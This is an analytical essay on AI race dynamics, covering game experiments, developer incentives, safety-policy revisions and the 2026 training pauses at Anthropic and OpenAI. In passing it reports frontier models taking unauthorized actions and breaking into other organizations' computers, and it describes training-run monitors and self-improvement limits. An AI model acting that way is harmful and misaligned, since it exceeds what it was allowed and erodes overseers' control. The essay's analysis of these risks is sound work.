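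Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five copies of a model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is not a clean test of the theory that races with more competitors are more dangerous.

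Instructions mattered far more. When the researchers told a model that its company's executive loved risk instead of avoiding it, the model chose Unsafe 51 to 98 percentage points more often. The human players' measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to their choices in the race.

A model may also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs 17%. The seven models in the main comparison are newer and may understand more. Their choices in this game are still poor evidence of what executives would do, because a sentence about the executive's character can reverse those choices.

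### Playing companies and governments

Other researchers have had people act out the AI race in *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams negotiate, spy, sign treaties and divide their research between capabilities and safety. A team that reaches the most advanced AI can deploy it, and a dice roll, weighted by the safety work done, usually determines whether the system is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three organizers saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

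In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Yet no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced system because of immediate safety concerns, although the organizers explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research until the end.

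Agreements to slow down or to build the technology jointly were rare and often broke down. After the teams signed one, the organizer could ask each team privately whether it would comply. Usually at least one well-resourced team cheated. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. The models in which a loser simply accepts its payoff omit this danger.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good endings almost always required coordination between rivals, and that a pause before the most advanced systems often prevented a catastrophe. The teams that succeeded stopped early, before anyone had a finished system to deploy. The organizers thought this caution was perhaps less realistic than the rest of the play.

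These games are more useful for identifying how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often it would. The three organizers helped design the exercise, judged the results of the players' moves and wrote the paper partly from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and one of its purposes was to make people aware of catastrophic risk. Players who came to learn about the dangers of a race may have raced because they thought that was the point. Teams also had nothing real to lose by gambling with humanity's survival, and they may have found it more fun than waiting.

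### From small games to a real race

The small stakes are a reason to doubt all these results, but it is hard to tell in which direction the results are biased. People might be much more careful with their lives than with €40, though the prize for winning an AI race is also far larger than £2, and a player's best choice depends on how the prize compares with the loss. The participants were also students and online volunteers, who answer to nobody for the result, whereas a chief executive has investors, employees and perhaps a government to satisfy.

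Players in the money games could not fine a rival or enforce a promise, although each player in the two-person race could see every move the rival made. The games therefore tested only voluntary restraint, and their failures are weak evidence about how a treaty with penalties would work. The games were also short. Companies that deal with each other for years have more time to build trust and more to lose by breaking it, but they could not learn from a disaster that permanently ended those dealings.

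The collective-risk experiments probably give too hopeful a picture of AI races in one way, because a generous majority can make up for a free rider. If one player pays nothing, the other five can pay €24 each, reach the €120 target and still keep €16 each. Careful AI developers cannot make up for a rival that keeps racing, because slowing down further does not make the rival's system safer.

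## Why worried developers keep going

Even if restraint looks futile to a careful developer because its rivals keep racing, that alone doesn't justify building something that could kill everyone, including its own staff. Developers have given several other reasons for continuing, and their critics have suggested less flattering ones, but each holds only under certain conditions.

### Private gains and shared losses

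An executive who builds a dangerous system keeps part of the gain and shares the possible loss with eight billion people. Suppose a new model would be worth $100 billion, with $20 billion going to the company's shareholders and the rest to users. An executive who owns 1% of the company would gain $200 million. If he would accept a 1% chance of death for $100 million, he values his life at $10 billion. He therefore expects to gain on balance as long as the model raises the chance that everyone dies by less than two percentage points.

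Other people are poorer. Suppose that on average they would accept a 1% chance of death for $10,000, which values each life at $1 million. Eight billion lives are then worth $8 quadrillion, so the world as a whole should accept the model only if the added risk is below about 1 in 80,000. The executive would accept a risk 1,600 times as high because he gets 1/500 of the benefit but bears only 1/800,000 of the loss.

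This example involves no rival, so a monopolist would also take too much risk. An agreement among several such executives wouldn't solve the problem, since all of them would accept a 1% risk.

Matthew Barnett replies that the benefits also spread beyond the company, but this does not help much here, because four fifths of the money already goes to users. The reply would help more if the main benefit were a longer life, and Amodei's case for AI does rest heavily on medicine. In that case the executive would gain about as much from a cure for cancer as anyone else, just as he would lose as much from extinction, so his judgment would be closer to the public's.

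Greed also fails to explain why developers keep going when the risk is high. The executive in the example would stop if he thought this one model carried a 10% risk. A developer who puts the total risk at 10% or more and keeps going must have some other reason, such as a belief that the danger would exist even if he stopped.

### The replacement argument

In June 2025, Elon Musk said that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather take part than watch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Other developers add that someone less careful would lead if they stopped.

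A worried developer can have a good argument for staying in the race if its rival is more dangerous. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of causing doom if it finishes first, its only rival has a 30% chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. If the company stays in the race, the overall risk is 25%. If it leaves, the risk is 30% multiplied by the chance that the rival finishes on its own. Staying is therefore safer only if that chance is above 83%.

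The answer changes if the company's presence makes its rival hurry. If competition adds five percentage points to the risk from each company, the overall risk if it stays is 30%. Leaving can't make the risk higher than that, even if the rival is certain to finish.

If five developers all reason this way, each sees that the other four will carry on without it, and stays to keep a worse company from winning. Each may be right about the effect of leaving alone, but the other four are staying for the same reason, and if all five left, nobody would be there to replace them. They also can't all be right that they are more careful than their replacements. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with the enmity of 0.6 used earlier, a fifth team raises the risk of disaster from 58% to 67%, so a team that joined to make the race safer would make it more dangerous unless it behaved very differently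 from the rest.

People worried about AI risk founded several of the frontier developers. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Former OpenAI employees who disagreed with its approach to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons before he started his own AI company, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start another. The founders who left OpenAI may have been more careful than the people they left, but each new company also added a competitor.

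Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the argument is always sincere. They report that AI engineers now answer worried parents by saying that China would otherwise build the technology first. They write that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began, and that someone who thought both outcomes terrible would at least mention a treaty. The leaders of the two largest American developers have since suggested something close to a treaty. Amodei proposed seeking terms with authoritarian governments, and Altman called for global standards at the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

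### Investors, shares and contracts

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial public offering ever, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. For shareholders to earn even 5% a year on that valuation, the company would eventually have to make $75 billion in annual profit. It would have little hope of doing so if it stopped improving its models while its rivals carried on. Long contracts for computing power add to the pressure. If a company has agreed to rent, say, $10 billion worth of chips a year, it pays more than $800 million for every month they sit idle.

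Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic, in a filing before the offering, described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps build the next. Taken to its end, this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people taking part. Anthropic has warned that this could make it easier for humans to lose control. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports a complaint by the physicist Max Tegmark that the company's leaders warn the public about self-improvement while boasting of it to investors. The filing doesn't prove that Anthropic is speeding up for the money, because any company selling shares has to explain why it will beat its rivals. But Anthropic did invite investors to pay for faster self-improvement, and they will expect the company to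 deliver it.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares. This weakens the motive to get rich, but a founder who hopes to fund charity with his shares still wants their price to rise. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit and one of Anthropic's harshest critics, alleges that the company's leaders also fund most work on AI safety, and that researchers who might criticize them therefore fear losing money or jobs.

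Developers can find even a short delay hard to accept. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing releases, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

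Investors may be more patient than executives think. When Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The gain was worth well over $200 billion. The shares may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. They also have limited power over the company. Anthropic's legal form obliges its board to weigh a public mission against profit, and an independent trust can elect most of the board, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains.

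### A race to the top

Some developers believe that their work makes everyone safer. In the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei describes this as a "Race to the Top". A company that builds AI carefully can publish its safety methods for others to use. It can attract the best researchers, which pushes rivals to match its practices, and it can tell the public about the risks. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

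This differs from the replacement argument, which would hold even if nobody imitated the careful company. There is some evidence of imitation. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and other leading companies then published their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Less than a day after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman matched the promise.

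Amodei admits that a company has more power to raise other developers' standards when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Suppose the chance of doom would be 30% without Anthropic, that its example lowers this to 25%, and that each lost year of preparation raises the risk by a ninth. If Anthropic brings dangerous systems forward by one year, the risk is about 28%, still lower than it would have been without the company, but if it brings them forward by two years, the risk rises to about 31%, which is higher.

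Nobody has measured either effect, but there is evidence that Anthropic's progress is speeding up. At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the difference to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Zvi describes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

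A cautious company may also make building AI look respectable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but argues that by building AI they make it "okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who debated Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but still said it would be better if nobody were moving toward superintelligence. Many Anthropic employees probably hold both of Miles's views.

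### Getting used to the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think that explanations based on incentives make people sound more calculating than they are. They accept that such reasoning plays a part. An engineer at OpenAI, for example, may believe that the company will destroy the world with or without him, and that he can earn a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime. But Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on ordinary human failings, beginning with habit.

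They write that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually trade double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of human extinction. Other professions have also grown used to needless risk. For more than two decades, anesthetists accepted a death rate of 1 to 10 patients per 10,000 because it seemed low compared with the rate of surgical complications. Simple monitoring standards later cut the death rate by a factor of about a hundred.

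The comparison with bridges is not quite fair to developers who believe the replacement argument. If an engineer refuses to build an unsafe bridge, it usually doesn't get built, but if a lab refuses to build an unsafe AI, a rival may build one instead. Habit could still explain why these developers stay so calm about building it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives believe in the danger only in the abstract. They can follow the argument and repeat its conclusion without imagining the deaths of their own friends and children. People who took the danger to heart around 2015 did not start AI companies, so the founders were people who had somehow convinced themselves that everything would be fine. Founders of new companies also tend to be optimists.

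Much of this is guesswork, as those who propose it say, and people easily find psychological explanations for views they disagree with. The claim about selection is the easiest to check. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their own warnings. Several safety researchers at major labs had also resigned in the preceding months, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). If the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will be less worried on average. But more than a thousand employees who were worried enough to sign the July petition stayed in their jobs.

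If people don't feel a danger they accept in theory, they should react more to a frightening event than to another argument. Developers had known the arguments for a decade or more, but they began to pause training only after their own systems had broken into other companies' computers. But the break-ins were also new evidence, so a purely rational developer would have reacted too.

### How rivals enter the safety rules

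Fear of less careful rivals has also changed companies' written commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous abilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that a dangerous ability adds little risk if people can already get it elsewhere.

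The argument that one more system adds little risk makes sense for misuse. If one chatbot will explain how to make a pathogen, a terrorist gains little from a second. The argument is less convincing for misalignment, because each system that people can't control is a danger in its own right.

The clause could also lower standards over time. Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 4 out of 10. If the two careful ones follow a rule like OpenAI's, they may drop to just above 4. If the third later improves to 6, the other two must stay above 6 but don't have to return to 9 and 8.

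Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its 2023 policy had ruled out training or releasing models beyond certain risk levels without the required protections, even if this meant pausing while competitors continued. Anthropic had already relaxed the policy in smaller ways. For instance, it had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards in detail before building a model that needed the third, but in May 2025 it released such a model, Claude Opus 4, without having published the full definition. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated.

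In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety pledge and removed the promise to pause even if its competitors did not. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company would no longer bind itself in advance, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic still says that it will hold back a dangerous model, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead", according to Axios, as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

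A pause under this rule can last only as long as the lead. By Amodei's account, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the rule would rarely require more than a few months of waiting. If every developer adopted it, the leader would wait for the others to catch up, and after that none of them would have to wait.

*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), a statement published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, says that the company warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for rules in its own favor. More than 1,000 people have signed, including the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, argued that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while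 it weakens its earlier commitments, according to Exame.

Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, campaigns for faster AI development. Both supporters and opponents of faster development can accuse a company of hypocrisy, so the signatures don't amount to a call for a pause. The statement also doesn't refute Anthropic's stated reason, because a hypocritical company could still be right that pausing alone would achieve little.

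A better reply is that in a stag hunt, an unconditional promise to pause would have made Anthropic's rivals more willing to hold back too. By dropping the promise, the company gave them one more reason to race. But it is doubtful that they ever relied on it much, because Anthropic could drop it at any time, and did so before it ever had to pause.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that year both companies held back more than their rules required. They stopped parts of their training four times between July and December, though no law or treaty obliged them to.

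| | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model could be a dangerous hacker |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Unauthorized actions by its own models |
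| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. During its summer pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

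The pause did bring some lasting changes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger barriers between the company's models and the internet, and automatic monitoring of all reinforcement learning in which capable models use tools. Staff are expected to stop a run if the monitors raise a serious alarm and they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI will keep using this extra computing power long after the two-week pause, much like an alignment tax.

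Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause about two weeks after OpenAI did. It had stopped because of two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two companies therefore seem to have reacted to similar incidents of their own, and there is no sign that either stopped because the other had. Models from Google and Meta had also broken into other organizations' systems. The timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* includes those incidents but no pause by Google or Meta. In August, a PYMNTS headline contrasted OpenAI's approach with Meta's: *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

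Commentators also questioned how much the labs had given up by pausing. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, saw an informal lull that August but noted that the labs might simply be short of computing power or limiting their spending before going public. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that so many people were using OpenAI's new model, Astra, in September that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that is short of chips gives up less by pausing, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers. OpenAI, however, wrote that its new security measures had brought great cost and delay to its research.

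Astra was also the model that prompted the August alarm. On August 7, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the critical level of hacking ability, and by September 11 it had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra.

That same week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might pace its development along with other labs, but that some of them might not agree, The Business Times reported. OpenAI's second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, bringing the total for both pauses to less than four weeks. On September 28, the company halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. By October 23 it was again using reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, now with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

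### An accord without penalties

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia came closest to a joint commitment when they signed the White House Accord on September 29. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they agreed to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole process and make sure problems get fixed.

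Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times. A signatory that skipped its audits would risk only embarrassment.

The accord could still help a later agreement on speed, because outside auditors would make it harder for a company to race in secret. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI has taken steps in the same direction. But both had promised to do so about two weeks before the accord, so it is hard to credit the accord for these changes.

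### What came out in the meantime

None of this kept new models off the market for long. By November 19 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google had released two versions of Gemini 4, Hydrogen and Neon. OpenAI released the new version of Astra within eight weeks of halting the previous one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported scores of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 61 for Neon on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race this close is very dangerous when the scores are public.

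Progress out of public view may have been faster still. In November Pachocki published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which tracks how badly the company's models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. This measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

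Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.70. OpenAI's models began to solve major open problems in mathematics at a loss of 0.76. Going from there to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A pause of a few weeks matters much more at the new rate, but developers would also have to hold back much more progress during it.

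The new rate may not last. Pachocki attributes most of the speed-up to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied the delayed research and unused computing power all at once. If so, the steep drop in loss reflects a company catching up. This account fits the earlier numbers, which Zvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*: the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no such break in the trend. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from writing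 longer answers.

The loss data also can't show whether the summer pause worked, because OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning and the loss measures pretraining. The steep part of the curve began months before any of the pauses and is based on only a few models, so a two-week gap wouldn't be visible.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's latest delay is the most deliberate of the four. Amodei said no particular incident had caused it, and that the company would extend it if he was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Anthropic also had a small lead at the time, and its policy still calls for holding back in that position.

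METR estimates that Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before, so a year brings as much progress as 104 weeks at the old speed. Even if the six-week pause covered all the company's work, the year would still bring 92 weeks' worth, and the pause covers only the pretraining of one model.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. Two extra weeks would lower the pace by about 14% if each model took 12 weeks to build the next, and by half if it took two weeks. Even if AI systems could build their successors almost instantly, the company would be limited to about 26 generations a year. But the rule binds only Anthropic, so a rival without it would pull ahead once development was fast enough for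 the wait to matter.

OpenAI replied within hours in an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for common limits on how far AI may surpass people. It announced no delay of its own. The company said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

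## When a minority is enough to cause the disaster

Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't bind other developers. Whether that matters depends on how developers' separate choices combine. Suppose four developers score 9 out of 10 for their precautions and a fifth scores 2. If everyone's safety depends on the average, the result is 7.6. If it depends on the least careful developer, the result is 2, and the other four can't raise it by being more careful.

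### Sums, best shots and weakest links

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described three rules by which individual efforts can produce a shared result. Under the rule economists had usually assumed, only the sum counts, as with greenhouse gases, where a ton does the same damage whoever emits it. Under a best-shot rule, the largest single effort counts. One laboratory that finds a vaccine is enough, however little the others achieve. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest effort counts. Countries that had wiped out smallpox at home had to keep guarding against it while it was spreading anywhere else.

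| What decides the result | Scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 | The 2 rises to 5 | The 9s rise to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 7.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| The best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| The weakest link | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Alignment research is close to a best-shot problem, because one team could find a method and publish it for everyone. Using the method is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a developer that skips it can still build a system that escapes human control.

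The weakest-link rule is an extreme case, though. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing doom and a fifth has a 30% chance, all independent. The total risk is about 33%. If the four careful developers eliminated their own risk, the total would fall only to 30%, but if the careless one halved its risk, the total would fall to about 18%. The careful developers' efforts still reduce the total risk, but by much less. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls such intermediate cases "weaker link" situations.

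Hirshleifer's main result is surprisingly hopeful, since he showed that people neglect a shared good less under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule. They neglect it more under the best-shot rule. On an island where each farmer maintains a stretch of the surrounding dike, the weakest-link rule applies. If the others have built theirs three meters high, a farmer who stops at two meters floods his own fields along with everyone else's, so he can't leave the work to his neighbors. With a vaccine, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to find it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Hirshleifer also used the theory to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters,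 when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

One reason AI developers wouldn't behave like the farmers is that the farmers all want a high dike. If one farmer is convinced that the sea will never rise above one meter, he builds his stretch one meter high, and his neighbors may as well stop there too. In the same way, a developer that thinks alignment risk is tiny can set the level of safety for everyone. Another reason is that a farmer who builds the lowest stretch only saves himself some work, whereas a developer that takes fewer precautions may win the race.

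Even developers who all want to pause together have to trust one another, and that gets harder as their number grows. In the earlier stag hunt with a 30% risk, each of two developers waited only if it was at least 68% sure that the other would. Suppose the payoffs stay the same but a single racer is enough to spoil the pause. A developer that regards its rivals' choices as independent must then be about 91% sure that each will wait if it has four rivals, and 98% sure if it has 19.

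### Strategies that need everyone

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for reducing AI risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy, such as legislation, needs most people to cooperate, and a local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place. He thought that unanimous strategies were hopeless and that majoritarian ones could work, given decades of effort, but only if a single defector could not cause a global catastrophe. Whether a single defector could do so was, in his view, a fact about AI that nobody could change by wishing or voting.

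Yudkowsky therefore leaned toward a local strategy, in which one project builds the first superhuman AI and aligns it successfully. This assumes that the first such system becomes powerful enough to determine what happens afterward. If later, misaligned systems could still overpower it, every project would have to succeed. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up, since some project would eventually fail. The local strategy also gives every worried developer a reason to hurry, because only the first project can carry it out.

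In 2022 he argued that the world can't simply decide not to build such systems, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He wrote that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. Even if all the strongest developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He didn't derive either number from data, but others can check how likely it is that one of several developers refuses to stop, and how soon those behind the leader catch up.

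### How small chances add up

Suppose n developers are able to build a dangerous system, all of them agree to pause, and each has a probability d of racing anyway. If their choices are independent, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − d)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one holdout is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Each developer's chance of racing | 2 developers | 5 developers | 20 developers |
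|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 99% |

If each of 20 developers is 95% likely to keep to the pause, the pause will still probably fail. For a 90% chance that nobody races, each developer's chance of racing must be about 0.5% or less. With five developers, the limit is about 2%.

A pause also has to last as long as alignment takes. If each of five developers has a 1% chance of breaking it in any given year, the chance that at least one does is 5% in the first year but 39% over ten years.

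The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that developers decide independently. AI companies read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and answer to some of the same governments, so whatever persuades one to stop will probably persuade others. Suppose the evidence of danger has a 90% chance of being convincing. If it is, each developer has a 1% chance of racing, and if it isn't, each has a 41% chance. Each developer's overall chance of racing is still 5%, but with 20 developers, the chance that at least one races is 26% rather than 64%. If all 20 always made the same choice, it would be 5%.

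Developers' choices can also depend on one another in a way that makes a pause more likely to fail. A company might race because the others have stopped, since it stands to gain more with fewer competitors. In the extreme case, exactly one of the 20 developers always races, so the pause is certain to fail even though each developer has only a 5% chance of being the one that races.

There are closer to five frontier developers than 20, which makes the argument weaker than the usual arithmetic suggests. But developers also differ in how likely they are to race. If four have a 5% chance of racing and the fifth has a 60% chance, the chance that at least one races is 67%, slightly higher than with 20 developers at 5% each. One unwilling developer is enough, and there are already candidates, so Musk's prediction that research was unlikely to slow and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" are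 better evidence for the first premise than any count of companies.

### The most optimistic judge

A developer may hold out without being greedy or afraid of losing. Suppose several developers care only about the common good, and each estimates the net benefit of training a model that would in fact do more harm than good. Each estimate may be too high or too low, and each developer goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. The model then gets built if even one developer overestimates the benefit by enough, whatever the average developer thinks. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the goods are worth.

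In their example, the true value of the project is −1, and the errors in developers' estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time, and this 16% replaces d in the formula for holdouts. The last column of the table shows the results if better evidence halved the developers' typical error.

| Number of developers | Someone goes ahead, typical error 1 | Someone goes ahead, typical error 0.5 |
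|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Better evidence helps a great deal, especially when there are few developers. Voting would also help. If five developers with the larger errors went ahead only when at least three were in favor, they would make the mistake about 3% of the time instead of 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good make themselves less likely to do so. They can share their evidence, vote, or defer to an existing law. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should do so on any positive estimate, but each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1.

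All of this depends on the most optimistic developer deferring to people it believes are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of five nations that could each carry out a project to change the world's climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, but the vote would achieve nothing if the fifth wants to vote too but will go ahead whatever the result.

A vote among those able to build the technology also leaves out people who could have learned to build it but decided early on that it was a bad idea. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the people who took AI risk to heart around 2015 did not found AI companies. If they are right, a vote among AI companies would favor going ahead even if every company voted honestly and accepted the result.

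The curse can also block good projects. When a treaty needs every signature, the party most pessimistic about it decides for everyone, as can happen with a veto in the UN Security Council. A safety agreement that required every frontier developer's consent could fail this way, even if all of them wanted the best for humanity.

One objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that it is not at all clear from history that their principle would have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that people in the past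 may have been too obedient for other reasons, in which case the curse helped to correct for that.

The historical record is a poor guide to doom. A society can let many people try things and keep what works, as long as it survives the failures. No later success could make up for human extinction. But this argument assumes that the chance of doom is substantial, which the optimistic developer disputes. If the true value of the next model is positive, a single bold developer benefits everyone by building it.

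The errors of real AI developers are also unlikely to be independent, since they run similar tests on similar models. If they all made the same mistakes, having five developers instead of one would not make it more likely that someone goes ahead. The curse is therefore probably milder for AI than in the example, but it still means that persuading every developer to put humanity first would not be enough.

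### Whether holdouts can get there alone

A developer that refuses to stop matters only if it can build a dangerous system. If the holdout is one of the leading American companies, it already has the chips, the staff and the ideas. A smaller or foreign holdout may be getting much of its progress from the leaders, in which case it will slow down when they do.

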